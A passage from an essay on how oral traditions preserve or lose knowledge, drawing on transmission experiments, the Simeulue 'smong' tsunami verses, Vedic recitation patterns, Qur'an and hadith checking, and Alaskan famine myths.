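Enquist and colleagues treat the survival of a tradition as a problem of copying. The anthropologists Dan Sperber and Olivier Morin think copying explains much less of that survival. In their view, people rebuild what they hear from fragments and from what they already know, and the rebuilt versions drift towards forms that people find easy or appealing, which Sperber calls attractors. If a row of people each copy the previous person's scribble, it soon becomes unrecognisable. But if they copy a slightly wobbly five-pointed star, most will draw the star they already know instead of reproducing the wobbles, so the star lasts.

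In *How Traditions Live and Die* (2016), Morin argues that a tradition lasts when it is attractive enough for many people to take it up and pass it on many times, and that careful copying alone will not save a dull one. He agrees with Enquist and colleagues about the value of many transmissions but, unlike them, asks why people pass traditions on.

In *Imitation explains the propagation, not the stability of animal culture*, Claidière and Sperber (2009) reviewed chain experiments with chimpanzees and other animals and built a formal model. They concluded that imitation may well explain how a behaviour spreads but is not faithful enough to explain why the behaviour stays the same over generations. In *What explains the stability of animal culture?*, Claidière attributes persistence to ecological and psychological factors instead. This evidence comes from animals, so it supports the account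 of human stories only by analogy. Both camps agree, however, that a single line of imperfect copying cannot preserve a tradition.

An attractor can stabilise a story while destroying the information in it. Suppose that villages on one coast start with accounts of ten different floods, and that after some centuries they all tell the same tale of an angry god who drowned the greedy. The tale may then last for a very long time, but nobody could work out from it which flood a village had suffered, how high the water came or where people had fled. Even if a story has stayed the same for 300 years, it may already have been inaccurate at the start of that period.

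Attraction also weakens the case for several teachers, because it leads them to make the same errors. If three tellers each replace a strange detail with the same familiar one, a learner who compares their versions will become more confident in the mistake. Bartlett's English readers, for example, would probably all have changed the canoes into boats eventually.

Experiments give some idea of what people keep when they pass on stories. Derex and colleagues list studies in which written stories lost positive information faster than negative, non-social information faster than social, and details that contradicted a stereotype faster than those that fitted it. Large language models show many of the same biases when they summarise the same material, which suggests that the ordinary human writing they learned from has these biases too. Breithaupt et al. (2018), in *Fact vs. Affect in the Telephone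 Game*, found that when people retold stories, they preserved how surprising the stories were even when the facts changed.

Some of this should help a warning survive. A sea that suddenly withdraws and then kills people is negative and surprising, so the danger may be easy to remember. The instructions are more likely to be lost, because a distance or a waiting time stirs little emotion. This would fit the Czech settlers who, after great floods, seem to have kept the idea of building higher without knowing how high.

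### What chain experiments can and cannot show

Critics of chain experiments object that people outside the laboratory learn repeatedly and from several others, whereas each person in a simple chain learns once, from one predecessor. Derex and colleagues accept this but defend the simplicity because it lets researchers change one thing at a time. They cite the comparison of one and two cultural parents as an example of making the design more realistic while keeping it controlled.

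Chains are therefore useful for finding out which details people drop first, or whether a second source helps, but they are a poor way to estimate how long a tradition will last. The "generations" are often minutes apart, the participants usually have no stake in the story, and nobody scolds them for mistakes. Researchers cannot simply put the fidelity measured in such a chain into the formula *p*ⁿ to estimate how long a village's flood story will last.

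Derex and colleagues found that people can lose knowledge even when the record of it is perfect. In their experiment, 570 participants played a computer game in which they combined items into tools and used the tools to build virtual totem poles. Some played in 53 chains of four people, where each player worked for 25 minutes and inherited a complete list of the previous player's successful recipes. Others played four sessions on separate days and kept their own lists from one session to the next.

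Scores rose along the chains, but the returning players did much better. After three sessions they needed 3.2 minutes to rebuild what they had inherited, while players in the chains needed 8.7 minutes, although the returning players had more to rebuild. The lists gave players the recipes but no practice in using them, and left out failed combinations. In the chains, rebuilding took up 20% of a session after one generation and 35% after three, so each new player had less time for discovery.

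Some participants played in groups instead, where they could look at each other's lists at any time. The average player in a group of four checked someone else's list about 14 more times per session than the last player in a chain did.

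## Warnings carried in songs and stories

People retelling a story in prose can change almost any word without anyone noticing, but a wrong word in a song may spoil the rhyme or the beat. The psychologist David Rubin used this constraint in *Memory in Oral Traditions* (1995) to explain how epics, ballads and children's counting-out rhymes can last for generations without writing. The plot limits what can happen next, imagery gives the singer a scene to describe, rhythm limits the number of syllables, and rhyme limits how a line can end. Each of these leaves many possible words, but very few satisfy all of them. Singers also recall a piece in order, so each line cues the next.

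Rubin and Wanda Wallace had tested part of this idea in 1989. They asked people for a word with a certain meaning, such as a mythical being, or with a certain ending, such as "-ost". People gave the intended word (here, "ghost") 14% of the time from the meaning alone and 19% of the time from the ending alone. With both clues, they gave it 97% of the time.

A tsunami warning from the Indonesian island of Simeulue shows how the constraints combine. Rahman and Sutton (2018), in *How a century old local story saved thousands of lives*, print these lines in Devayan, the island's main language:

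| Line | Meaning | What limits the singer's choice |
|---|---|---|
| Anga linon ne mali | If the earthquake is strong | Starts the sequence and sets the final sound |
| Uwek suruik sahuli | and the water then draws back | The second event, an image of bare seabed, and the rhyme |
| Maheya mihawali | hurry | What people must do next, and the rhyme |
| Fano me senga tenggi | to a higher place | Where they must go, and a final "-i" |

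Each line, as spelled here, has about seven syllables. A singer who forgets the last word needs a two-syllable word that means "high" and ends in "-i", and few words other than *tenggi* fit.

Yet the ending varies. *The role of oral traditions in internalizing smong wisdom* (Ramli, Gadeng and colleagues, 2024) includes a version that a grandmother sings to her grandchildren. Her last line ends in *aktaek*, which breaks the rhyme but keeps the instruction to go to high ground, so in this case the plot preserved the instruction better than the sound did.

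Verse protects only the details that its form constrains. If a line gave the height of a safe hill, a singer could replace the number with another of the same length without making the song sound worse. People can also remember a poem's words but forget their meaning. A poem from the Mentawai Islands, farther south along the same coast, ends with people fleeing, probably from a tsunami. It repeatedly addresses *teteu*, which people usually take to mean "grandfather". Yulianto and colleagues point out that the word can also mean "earthquake", which would make the poem a warning.

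### Impossible details in folktales

Some stories may also last because of what happens in them. Norenzayan, Atran and colleagues (2006), in *Memory and Mystery*, studied ideas that break basic expectations about the world, such as a talking animal. They gave people lists of ideas and tested their memory again a week later. People remembered lists with a few impossible items better than lists with none or lists made up mostly of them. The researchers also found that famous Brothers Grimm tales were more likely than obscure ones to contain a few impossible elements, usually two or three.

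The study's memory test used lists and its folktale comparison measured popularity, so the two parts didn't test quite the same thing. Publishers and film-makers have also helped decide which Grimm tales are famous.

Later experiments qualified the memory result. Gonce, Upal and colleagues (2006) found that people recalled ordinary ideas better than slightly impossible ones when no story surrounded them. Porubanova, Shaw and colleagues (2014) found that people remembered ideas that broke cultural expectations, such as an illiterate teacher, better than impossible ones, such as a speaking cat. So the surrounding story matters, and surprise may matter more than impossibility; the four lines from Simeulue contain nothing impossible.

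### The smong of Simeulue

On 4 January 1907 a tsunami struck Simeulue, an island less than 100 kilometres off Sumatra. Martin, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Reassessment of the 1907 Sumatra "Tsunami Earthquake"*, report that Dutch colonial records put the death toll there at 1,818 or more. According to island tradition, up to 70% of the population died. McAdoo, Dengler and colleagues (2006), in *Smong*, report that every survivor of the 2004 tsunami they spoke to on the island told them a version of the 1907 story. Some described bodies in the tops of coconut trees more than ten metres high.

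Survivors of the 1907 tsunami taught their descendants to run to the hills if there was a strong earthquake and the sea receded. They called the danger *smong*. *Smong means more than tsunami* (Rahman, Sakurai and colleagues, 2022) explains that the word covers the whole sequence of earthquake, receding sea and giant wave. Nobody knows how old the word is. It doesn't appear in the languages of the traders and migrants who influenced the island, and some islanders think it imitates the boom of the wave.

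In *What's in a name?*, Sutton, Paton and colleagues (2020) argue that having a specific word helped the islanders keep the memory after the emotion had faded. Ramli and colleagues describe how islanders also fear the word and avoid joking with it, which should make people more likely to believe someone who shouts it. But a word alone is not enough, because people on the mainland had their own terms, *ie beuna* around Banda Aceh and *gloro* in Singkil, and Rahman and Sutton say that the knowledge attached to them had faded.

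On Simeulue the warning travelled by three routes:

- **Lullabies (*nanga-nanga*).** Mothers and grandmothers sing these to children up to about the age of five, often while rocking them in a cloth cradle.
- **Stories (*nafi-nafi*).** Older people tell these to anyone. They contain practical details that the short verse leaves out, such as taking sugar, clothes, matches and a knife to the hills.
- **Songs (*nandong*).** People perform these at weddings and other gatherings, and grandparents sing them at home.

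This kind of redundancy keeps knowledge alive when individual teachers are unreliable. A child who missed the message in the lullaby could still hear it in a grandfather's story or a wedding song. The lullaby also includes a request to remember the message, and the stories include an instruction to pass it on.

### What happened in 2004

The northern tip of Simeulue was about 40 kilometres from the epicentre of the earthquake of 26 December 2004. Residents of Langi, on that coast, had eight minutes between the end of the shaking and the arrival of the tsunami. They climbed to ground 30 metres above the sea, and a wave 10 to 15 metres high then destroyed every house in the village. None of its roughly 800 people died. McAdoo and colleagues note that a high-tech system that needed 15 minutes to issue a warning would not have helped them. Elsewhere on the island people had about 20 minutes on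 average, and in the south the waves averaged three metres.

Local officials counted seven tsunami deaths among the island's 78,128 people. Other figures differ, partly because some include people killed by earthquakes:

- A United Nations count that McAdoo and colleagues cite gives 35 deaths from the earthquake and tsunami together. They think most of the 22 in the district around the capital, Sinabang, died in the earthquake, because the tsunami did not flood the town.
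- Islanders told Rahman and colleagues that the earthquake killed six people and the tsunami only three.
- ADRC, the Asian Disaster Reduction Center in Japan, gives eight deaths, and UN Indonesia gives six.
- Gaillard, Clavé and colleagues (2008), in *Ethnic groups' response to the 26 December 2004 earthquake and tsunami*, use 44. *Reconstructing Society Through Memory* (2026), an ethnographic study of the island, suggests that this figure may include deaths from a second earthquake in March 2005.

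Even 44 deaths would be only about 0.06% of the population. The tsunami caused by the March 2005 earthquake killed nobody on Simeulue, but it is a poor test of the tradition because many people were still living in inland camps.

### How much the story explains

Besides the story, the islanders had the advantage of nearby hills and an earthquake strong enough for everyone to notice. Most people in Thailand had not felt the earthquake.

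Jantang, on the mainland coast of Aceh, is a rough comparison. Its people also felt the earthquake, and they had more time than the people of Langi because the first wave arrived 20 minutes after the shaking stopped. By some reports, well over half of Jantang's roughly 10,000 people died. None of the four survivors McAdoo and colleagues interviewed there had known that an earthquake could cause a tsunami.

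But Jantang was also in a war zone. Many people mistook the noise of the sea for gunfire between the army and separatist rebels, so they stayed indoors, as they usually did during gunfights. Even people who understood the danger might have hesitated to run into hills where the rebels operated. Simeulue had largely escaped the conflict. Gaillard and colleagues, who compared the island with the cities of Banda Aceh and Meulaboh, also attribute the difference in deaths to what people knew and did, but they link that knowledge and behaviour to the conflict, local history and the national political economy.

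Accounts from islanders who were in Banda Aceh that morning avoid some of these problems, because the islanders faced the same wave in the same city as everyone else. Almahdi, a student from Simeulue, was on a high bridge when the sea receded. He shouted "Smong! Smong! Run! Run!", but the people near him didn't know the word and looked at him as if he were mad. He survived, and later saw many of their bodies in the river. Rahman and colleagues describe another student whose friends laughed at the word and called him a hillbilly. He persuaded them to leave anyway, and they lived. These are survivors' anecdotes, but they are good evidence that the warning worked only for people who already knew the story or trusted someone who did.

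Not everyone on Simeulue knew or obeyed the rule. ADRC surveyed about 500 residents, and about 46% said they had heard about tsunamis from family or friends. That figure may be too low if the interviewers used the word "tsunami", since the islanders' own word is "smong". When respondents saw the sea fall, about 57% went to high ground, while about 21% went to the coast to look. These percentages are approximate because the report's charts are hard to read, but they don't fit the usual account that the whole island ran at once. Perhaps enough people ran immediately for the others to follow, and the nearby hills gave latecomers a chance to escape.

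One of the people who went to look had moved to Simeulue from Nias, a neighbouring island that the 1907 tsunami had also hit. He had heard the smong story from neighbours, not from his family, and did not believe it, so while others fled, he walked to the shore to check. He saw a large dark wave coming, climbed a coconut tree, survived the first wave and then ran for the hills. The 2026 study takes his case as a sign that people believe the warning when they learn it from their own relatives. One case can't establish that, but it shows that someone can know a warning and still not act on it.

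### A memory of 97 years

Simeulue's success shows that oral tradition can preserve a warning for the 97 years, or about four generations, between the island's two tsunamis. It is sometimes taken as proof that warnings can last much longer, but many of the adults who ran in 2004 could have heard about the first wave from someone who had seen it. A child who was ten in 1907 would have turned 70 in 1967, and one man in the 2026 study learned the story from a grandfather who had escaped up a hill.

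The tradition is therefore near the limit of living memory and provides little evidence about survival over millennia. It did last longer than the effect of flood memory on Czech settlers, who seem to have lost their caution within two generations. But frequent earthquakes on the island give families a reason to repeat the rule.

The rhymed songs may also be younger than they seem. A cultural figure on the island told the researchers that he had compiled the *nandong smong* from existing proverbs, arranging them in rhyming stanzas so that people would enjoy them. He believed that some of the proverbs were hundreds of years old but that their reasoning about the smong dated from after 1907. The study doesn't give a date for his compilation.

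If he worked late in the century, then plain family stories preserved the warning for most of the 97 years, and rhyme did little to protect it. But a 72-year-old islander in The World's *Some people on Indonesia's Simeulue island relied on folklore* (2024) remembers a bedtime story from his father that closely resembles the verses. The wording could be that old, or decades of hearing the song could have shaped his memory. So smong is good evidence that families can pass on a warning, but weak evidence for Rubin's theory of verse.

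### Two earthquakes in one story

The rule is to run after strong shaking, but the earthquake that caused the 1907 tsunami shook the ground only gently, though for a long time. Martin and colleagues studied old Dutch newspapers and seismograms and found that this earthquake was large and that a second large one followed about 53 minutes later. The second was violent and wrecked houses on Nias. A newspaper of the time reported several shocks at Sinabang that did no damage.

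The Earth Observatory of Singapore's *The Legend that Saves Lives* (2020) states that people later merged the two earthquakes into one. Martin and colleagues are more cautious, because the second earthquake probably came after the tsunami reached Simeulue and earlier researchers recorded versions of the legend both with and without severe shaking. If people did merge them, they kept a useful rule but changed the story behind it. The rule worked in 2004 because that earthquake happened to be strong.

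The warning could fail if the next tsunami follows weak shaking. Seismologists call an earthquake a "tsunami earthquake" if its tsunami is much larger than its shaking would suggest. One struck the Mentawai Islands in 2010. The shaking was weak but lasted up to several minutes, and villagers did not leave at once, partly because stronger earthquakes in 2007 and 2009 had brought them no significant tsunami. Waves reached 17 metres above sea level and killed more than 500 people. Martin and colleagues think the fault near Simeulue could produce another such earthquake.

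They recommend teaching people to run after long shaking as well as strong shaking, though they concede that frightened people are bad at judging how long it lasts. A receding sea would still be a warning after a weak earthquake, but the verse joins the earthquake and the receding sea, so a listener might wait for both, and people at Langi had very little time to wait.

### How the tradition has changed since 2004

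The 2004 tsunami created a new generation of witnesses, and people also filmed it. For *Reconstructing Society Through Memory*, researchers interviewed 35 people on Simeulue in August and September 2024. Younger people still heard about the smong from their families but did not necessarily believe it until they saw footage of 2004. They also used social media to check how strong an earthquake had been. Videos and social media may make the warning more convincing, but anyone who looks up the magnitude before running loses time. The footage could also strengthen the idea that only a violent earthquake brings a tsunami.

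The islanders have also added more durable reminders. They perform the song every year on 26 December, the anniversary of the 2004 tsunami, and have built a smong monument in Sinabang. Around the 1990s, when few witnesses of the 1907 tsunami could still have been alive, people cemented the date "1907" onto its victims' graves.

Schools have taken over some of the teaching that grandparents did. According to UN Indonesia, every primary and junior high school on the island now teaches the smong. Musicians have recorded pop versions, and others have made animated videos in several languages. These may reach children whom the older songs no longer reach. Alfi Rahman, who has studied the tradition for years, told The World that most young islanders are not interested in speaking the local languages. A translation can keep the instruction, but it needs new rhymes. Rahman and colleagues worry that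 constant talk of "tsunami" will weaken interest in the smong, and that islanders may trust the story so much that they neglect other precautions.

### The Moken and the wave that eats people

The Moken of the Andaman Sea, who also escaped in 2004, had a more supernatural legend. In 2005, Moken from Thailand's Surin Islands told the American television programme *60 Minutes* about the *laboon*, a people-eating wave sent by angry ancestral spirits. Their warning relied on the behaviour of the sea, so it suited a coast where the shaking was weak and would also suit a tsunami earthquake.

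The legend could be much older than the smong story. Before 2004, the last tsunami of that size on the Thai coast struck about 550 to 700 years earlier. If the legend dates from then, people passed it down through more than 20 generations. But the Moken travel widely by boat and may have learned about such waves from a smaller or more distant tsunami. The legend gives no date or place, so there is no way to tell which tsunami it is based on.

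## Word-for-word recitation and its checks

The last word of the Simeulue verse can change without harm because listeners need only the gist. People who recite a sacred text often believe that it works only if they get every sound right, so they try to keep thousands of lines unchanged. Researchers disagree about whether anyone can do this without writing. Reciters' claims are not enough to settle the question, because some sincerely claim to repeat a text exactly when they don't.

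### Singers who said they never changed a word

In the 1930s the American classicist Milman Parry and his assistant Albert Lord recorded epic singers in Yugoslavia, many of whom could not read. In *The Singer of Tales* (1960), Lord reports that one singer, Demail Zogić, had learned a song from another, Sulejman Makić, and insisted that he sang it word for word and line for line as Makić did. On the recordings, the two men tell the same story in different words.

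Lord did not think Zogić was lying. These singers composed as they performed, filling each line from a stock of ready-made phrases and building scenes from familiar patterns. By "the same" they meant the same story, properly told. With this skill, a good singer could perform a long song after hearing it once. Avdo Međedović heard a song of 2,294 lines and sang it back in 6,313 lines.

Singers also vary a song when they repeat it. Rubin (2009), in *Oral Traditions as Collective Memories*, describes five ballad singers in North Carolina who sang "The Wreck of the Old 97" twice, about six months apart. No two performances were identical, though each singer stayed closer to their own earlier version than to anyone else's.

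The anthropologist Jack Goody found larger changes in the Bagre, a recitation that the LoDagaa of northwestern Ghana perform when they initiate members into an association of the same name. Its "White" part mainly goes through the ceremonies in order, and its "Black" part tells how people came by their knowledge of the world. Goody and Gandah (2002), in *The Third Bagre*, give the length of each recording:

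| Recording | White Bagre (lines) | Black Bagre (lines) |
|---|---|---|
| Birifu, first version | 6,133 | 5,515 |
| Birifu, second version | 3,940 | 5,764 |
| Gomble | 1,204 | 2,781 |
| Biro | – | 1,646 |

The same man recited the Black Bagre at Gomble and at Biro, only a few days apart. These two versions are the fairest comparison, because Goody took down the first Birifu version from dictation and the reciters performed the second outside its proper season. The content also changed from version to version. In one, God and the beings of the wild play a large part in how people learned their skills, while in another people invent their own culture. At Lawra, ten miles away, a legend about a clan's migration had in effect replaced the Black Bagre. The order of the ceremonies stayed much more stable, because others soon corrected anyone who made a mistake in it.

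Goody, Fara and Patterson (1998) argue in *Memory in Oral Tradition* that exact recall is rarer in oral cultures partly because it is often not needed. The Bagre is therefore good evidence of what happens to a long text when nobody checks the wording, but weaker evidence of how exactly people could recite one if they tried.

### The Vedic patterns

Brahmins, the hereditary priests of India, have tried harder than anyone to preserve texts word for word. Their oldest sacred text, the Rigveda, has 1,028 hymns and about 165,000 words. Staal (1986), in *The Fidelity of Oral Tradition and the Origins of Science*, estimates that poets composed it around 1500 BC, give or take a few centuries, and that priests fixed its wording around 1200 BC. That was about 128 generations ago.

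Sanskrit words change where they meet, much as English "a" becomes "an" before "apple". *Ehi* ("come") and *atra* ("here") join to make *ehyatra*. A pupil who learns only the joined text can easily lose track of the words inside it, so reciters also learn to say it in other arrangements. The table shows these arrangements for three words, a, b and c, and how often a reciter says each word in the middle of a long passage.

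| Pattern | What the reciter says | Times each word is said |
|---|---|---|
| Continuous text | abc | 1 |
| Separate words (*pada*) | a, b, c | 1 |
| Linked pairs (*krama*) | ab, bc | 2 |
| *Jata* | ab ba ab, bc cb bc | 6 |
| *Ghana* | ab ba abc cba abc | 13 |

After the *ghana* group shown, the reciter moves on one word and starts again with bc.

If a reciter drops b from the continuous text or the separate words, the result is "a, c", and nothing in the pattern reveals the gap. With linked pairs, each pair must begin with the word that ended the last one, so a reciter who forgets bc and jumps from ab to cd breaks the pattern. To drop b undetected, he would have to leave it out of two pairs and invent a new pair, ac.

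Swapping words also breaks the chain. A reciter who turns bc into cb starts the pair with the wrong word. In the *jata* pattern, a reciter who begins a group with ba instead of ab also ends it on a, but the next group starts with b. The *ghana* pattern runs three words forwards and backwards, so the reciter has to keep a longer stretch in order.

The separate words preserve each word's form, and the pairs restore the joins between words. Reversing a pair creates joins that are not in the text. By the rules Staal gives, the *jata* of "come here" would run *ehyatra, atrehi, ehyatra*. A pupil who wrongly believed that the first word was *ehya* would get the middle part wrong.

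The patterns catch slips better than they catch mistakes a pupil has learned thoroughly. If a teacher has replaced b with x, ax xa ax is just as regular as ab ba ab, and only someone who learned the text elsewhere will notice the change. The most elaborate patterns also came later than the linked pairs, so they cannot have protected the text in its first centuries.

### How pupils learn

Boys traditionally start learning to recite at seven or eight. *Literacy and Rationality in Ancient India* (Bronkhorst 2002) quotes a description of the training by K. Parameswara Aithal, who visited many accomplished reciters. The teacher recites a quarter of a verse and the pupil repeats it three times. They do this 12 times, then do the same with half-verses and whole verses, for a total of 108 repetitions (3 × 12 × 3). Learning the whole Rigveda with its separate words and linked pairs takes more than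 eight years, at ten to twelve hours a day.

Reciters also check each other. Staal noticed that they prefer to recite in pairs, and that two people together can recover more of the text than the same two separately. Among the Nambudiri brahmins of Kerala, who also use hand gestures to teach melodies (Gerety, *Digital Guru*), one branch of sacred chant had dwindled to about twenty families. Itti Ravi Nambudiri, one of its leading chanters, set out to write it down. He went over the chants repeatedly with his former pupils, who sometimes remembered what he had forgotten, and he accepted an uncertain chant only if several of them recognised it. The work was urgent because, as Finnegan (2025) points out in *Transmission, distribution and publication*, an oral work is lost when the last person who knows it dies, whereas a written one can turn up again after centuries.

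Intensive teaching does not seem to be enough to keep a text in memory without continued use. Bronkhorst cites a school in Tamil Nadu whose pupils memorise other temple texts exactly, using paper copies as an aid. Many forget much of what they learned once they go back to work in their temples, even though the school runs refresher courses.

### What agreement between distant schools shows

Scholars check modern recitations by comparing reciters with each other, since there are no recordings from 1000 BC. Two schools that separated long ago and had no further contact are unlikely to have made the same random mistake, so a line on which they agree probably predates the separation. Staal reports that the oral traditions of the Vedas vary less than the much later manuscripts, and that quotations of the Rigveda in other works always match it.

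This method dates the wording only to when the schools separated, and any error made before then will appear in both schools' versions. Priests from different schools also met at sacrifices and could have corrected each other, which weakens the evidence.

Small differences between the continuous text and the separate words suggest that the sound was not perfectly fixed from the start. For example, the second *n* of *nirnij*, as it appears among the separate words, is pronounced with the tongue curled back in the continuous text. The continuous text has also lost the original metre in places. Bronkhorst concludes that it reached its present form after the grammarian Panini, whom he places around 350 BC or later, and perhaps after 150 BC. If he is right, reciters have preserved the words for about 128 generations and the exact sounds for perhaps 90.

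### Does exact recall need a written text?

The psychologist Ian Hunter argued in *Lengthy Verbatim Recall* (1985) that people exactly reproduce passages of 50 words or more only when those passages come from a written text. Without a text, people can't compare two performances word by word, so they can't tell an exact repetition from a close one and have little reason to aim for exactness. Zogić fits this argument well. The folklorist Rosenberg recounts that Lord also saw singers begin to reproduce songs instead of composing them once they had picked up the idea of a fixed text, which Lord called "death to oral tradition". In Savage Minds' *oral history*, Goody recalls that LoDagaa friends who had gone to university came to treat his written version of the Bagre as the real one.

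Thrasher (1997), in *epics and oral traditions*, a discussion among scholars of India, reports that the literary scholar Walter Ong similarly knew of no verified case in which people had created a text even as long as the Nicene Creed and passed it on unchanged, all without writing.

The Vedic case answers part of Hunter's argument, because the patterns and a second reciter let people check a text without a written copy. Bards performed the Indian epic the *Mahabharata* for villagers and expanded it when the audience asked for more, so it varied a great deal, while fathers and teachers passed on the Vedas in strict and often secret isolation. Since both traditions were oral, the difference came from the training and the purpose.

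But the reciters we can test today live in a society full of books, and Thrasher notes that all the verified examples of long exact memorisation come from such societies. The case against Hunter therefore depends on how long Indians recited the Rigveda before they could write it down.

The earliest securely dated Indian inscriptions are those of the emperor Ashoka, from the third century BC. Harry Falk, who wrote the standard study of early Indian writing, thinks that script arrived during Ashoka's reign or just before it, and took centuries more to become precise enough to record Sanskrit. On that view, people passed on the text for at least 900 years, or 36 generations, without writing. Bronkhorst is less sure. Archaeologists in Sri Lanka have found inscribed potsherds that they date to between the sixth and early fourth centuries BC, and Panini knew a word for script. Even the earliest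 of these dates would leave about 600 years without writing.

Bronkhorst has also suggested, with much caution, that the separate-word version began as a written text, which would explain how *nirnij* escaped a change that affected spoken Sanskrit. A contributor to *epics and oral traditions* objected that it is hard to see why priests developed such laborious patterns if they relied on manuscripts. Perhaps they thought writing unfit for the Vedas. The Persian scholar al-Biruni found in the eleventh century that brahmins still refused to write the Vedas down, and he reported that they had forgotten and lost the Veda several times. Some older Indian texts mock reciters who use a manuscript, so at least a few people must have used one.

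The Rigveda's language is the best evidence that reciters preserved the text very closely before they had writing. Singers who recompose a song tend to replace old forms with current ones, yet the Rigveda is full of grammar that had disappeared from everyday speech. Nineteenth-century European scholars found that this grammar matched what they had worked out about early Indo-European languages, which the brahmins could not have known. This evidence is strong, though it cannot show that the reciters kept every syllable. Hunter's rule probably holds for most oral traditions, and the Vedas are probably an exception that required years of full-time training.

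### Checking the text and the carrier

Most societies that memorised long texts also used writing. Carr (2010) argues in *Torah on the Heart* that pupils in ancient Mesopotamia, Egypt and Greece learned literature by heart and used written copies to correct themselves. A Greek cup from around the fifth century BC shows a youth apparently reciting to a teacher who holds the text.

Muslims have kept the Qur'an both in writing and in memory since the seventh century. It has about 77,000 words, less than half as many as the Rigveda, and very many people know all of it by heart. Around 650 the caliph Uthman had a standard text copied and sent to the main cities. Early Arabic script left out most vowels and often the dots that distinguish one consonant from another, so a reader needed to have heard the words. In the opening chapter, for example, the same letters can be read as calling God the "master"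 or the "king" of the Day of Judgement, and both readings are accepted. Reciters supplied what the script left out but could say only what fitted the written letters. This redundancy is useful because written copies and memory tend to fail in different ways.

Pupils recite the Qur'an to a qualified teacher, who may then give them a license to teach that lists the line of teachers going back to Muhammad. In many mosques, the prayer leader recites the whole Qur'an over the night prayers of Ramadan, and a worshipper who knows it can correct mistakes aloud.

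Hadith are reports of what Muhammad said or did. Each comes with a chain of names listing the people who passed it on, and scholars judge the report partly by those people. The famous report that actions are judged by intentions reached the ninth-century collector al-Bukhari through six people, beginning with Muhammad's companion Umar. Critics asked whether each person could have met the next, whether they were honest and had a good memory, and whether their version agreed with those of their teacher's other pupils. They compiled large biographical dictionaries to answer such questions.

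In that report, the first four links are single individuals, and the chain branches out to many pupils only after the fourth. Comparing the pupils' versions can show what the fourth man taught, but not whether he had it right. Many scholars also let transmitters change a report's words while keeping its sense, so a sound chain is stronger evidence that the transmitters were reliable than that the wording is exact.

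People could also invent chains, so a chain's reliability depends on independent evidence about the people it names. The historian Joseph Schacht argued in 1950 that many legal hadith arose long after Muhammad and that their supporters later added the earliest names to the chains. Harald Motzki and others have since traced some reports back to the first century of Islam.

### Words that outlive their meaning

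None of these checks requires a reciter to understand the text. Bronkhorst met a respected reciter near Poona who had an "absolutely stunning" command of the Rigveda but readily admitted that he did not understand it. Many Muslims who know the Qur'an by heart do not speak Arabic, though they can learn its meaning from translations and commentaries.

In Vedic ritual, the sound of the verses matters more than their meaning. Before dawn on the main day of one sacrifice, a single priest recites about 360 verses taken from all over the Rigveda, in an order that often makes little sense as a text. Staal notes that a young pupil may know *agni*, "fire", only as a familiar sound. Buddhists later carried such formulas to China and Japan, where people copied the sounds without translating them. An early Indian ritualist called Kautsa held that the verses meant nothing, and a work on etymology includes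 arguments against him.

Because reciters kept the sounds, later scholars could work out much of what the poets had meant. This helps historians, but people in danger need to understand a warning in time to act on it. The Mentawai poem about people fleeing may be a tsunami warning that its reciters no longer recognise as one.

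## Rituals that store knowledge for famines

Vedic reciters kept their text exact because they believed it worked only if recited correctly. Hunters may believe the same about a ceremony before the spring hunt. *Scarcity and Survival* (Minc, 1986) argued that this belief lets rituals carry survival knowledge from one famine to the next, even when nobody alive remembers the last one.

Folktales, songs and histories survive only if people repeat them, and they change as tellers forget or embellish details. Rituals are less likely to be forgotten or changed, because people believe they must perform them correctly to get supernatural help. They therefore repeat rituals even when food is plentiful, and they have a reason to correct mistakes. But rituals take more food, work and time than stories do, and a ceremony with a fixed date may not come when people need it. Neighbouring groups can also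 share stories more easily than ceremonies. Minc therefore predicted that people would use stories to remember how to handle frequent, mild shortages, and rituals for rare, severe ones.

### Whales on the coast and caribou inland

Minc tested the idea on two peoples of northwest Alaska as they lived before about 1850. The Tareumiut, or "people of the sea", hunted bowhead whales, which supplied at least half of their winter food. The Nunamiut, or "inland people", drove caribou into corrals, and one group got about 90% of its winter calories from caribou. Neither people could feed a whole community on other animals if its main hunt failed.

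Bowheads were plentiful, but hunters could reach them only when a narrow channel of open water lay close to the shore ice. Minc compared whale catches between 1931 and 1977 with the spring weather. At Barrow, the number of crews and the size of the whale population explained 25% of the variation in the yearly catch, and adding four weather measures raised this to 76%. At Point Hope, adding one weather measure raised it from 28% to 44%. The 76% for Barrow is probably too high, because the method picked the best four of 12 weather measures using only 25 years of data.

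By her estimate, whaling went badly in 9 of those 47 years, or about one in five. That rate partly reflects her definition of a bad year as one more than a standard deviation below average, since about 16% of years would fall that low in any bell-shaped distribution. Older accounts are better evidence because they record food shortages at Point Barrow roughly every five years between 1837 and 1854.

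Caribou could become scarce in two ways. A herd can graze the same range for 10 to 15 years before it runs out of lichen and moves elsewhere, and the lichen then takes 20 to 50 years to recover. The total number of caribou also rose and fell. The northwest Alaskan herd shrank from several hundred thousand in the mid-1800s to several thousand by 1900, and peaked again around 1960. A herd in Greenland also rose and fell, with peaks in the 1740s, 1850s and 1960s. Minc inferred a natural cycle of 60 to 100 years, though some researchers blame firearms and overhunting for the Alaskan collapse.

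She also used tree rings going back to 1550. Wide rings indicate warm, dry years, which suit caribou but seem to bring poor whaling conditions. If so, the coast and the interior had their long bad periods at different times, and people from one could survive in the other. The evidence is weaker for the coast, where the catch records show no long cycle.

| Shortage | How often | What people did | Where Minc found the advice |
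|---|---|---|---|
| Seasonal | Late winter and early spring | Lived on stored meat and shared it | Mostly folktales |
| Local failure of whales or caribou | About one year in five on the coast, every 10 to 20 years inland | Moved within their own zone and hunted other animals | Both folktales and myths, with little emphasis |
| Regional failure lasting decades | Every 60 to 100 years inland, perhaps every 100 on the coast | Moved to the other zone and lived off its animals | Myths and hunting rituals |

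Moving was dangerous because people often attacked strangers. A man therefore tried to have at least one trading partner elsewhere who would protect him on a visit and feed him in a crisis. In ordinary years, coastal partners exchanged whale and seal oil for caribou skins. Successful hunting leaders strengthened these ties by giving away their surplus at feasts rather than stockpiling it for future disasters.

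### What the stories contained

Minc counted references to 32 themes, such as sharing, storage and travel, in 12 myths and 42 folktales. If all the themes had come up equally often, the myths would have had about 8 references to strategies for long regional crises, and the folktales 53. The myths actually had 18 and the folktales only 13. But the folktales often praised the family ties and generosity that help people through a lean season. Their typical characters include a poor orphan with no relatives to hunt for him and a rich man who ought to feed him.

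In one Nunamiut myth, the creator Aiyagomahala walks to Point Barrow to set up trade with the coast. He tells his people that every family should have a partner in each of the other groups, and he founds the Messenger Feast, to which one community invites another. Another myth describes a time when ice filled the mountain valleys and only people who could hunt sea animals on the coast survived. Minc warns that the storytellers may have learned some of this from scientists, or the ethnographer may have put it into scientific terms. People also recited stories when deciding how to handle an unusual problem.

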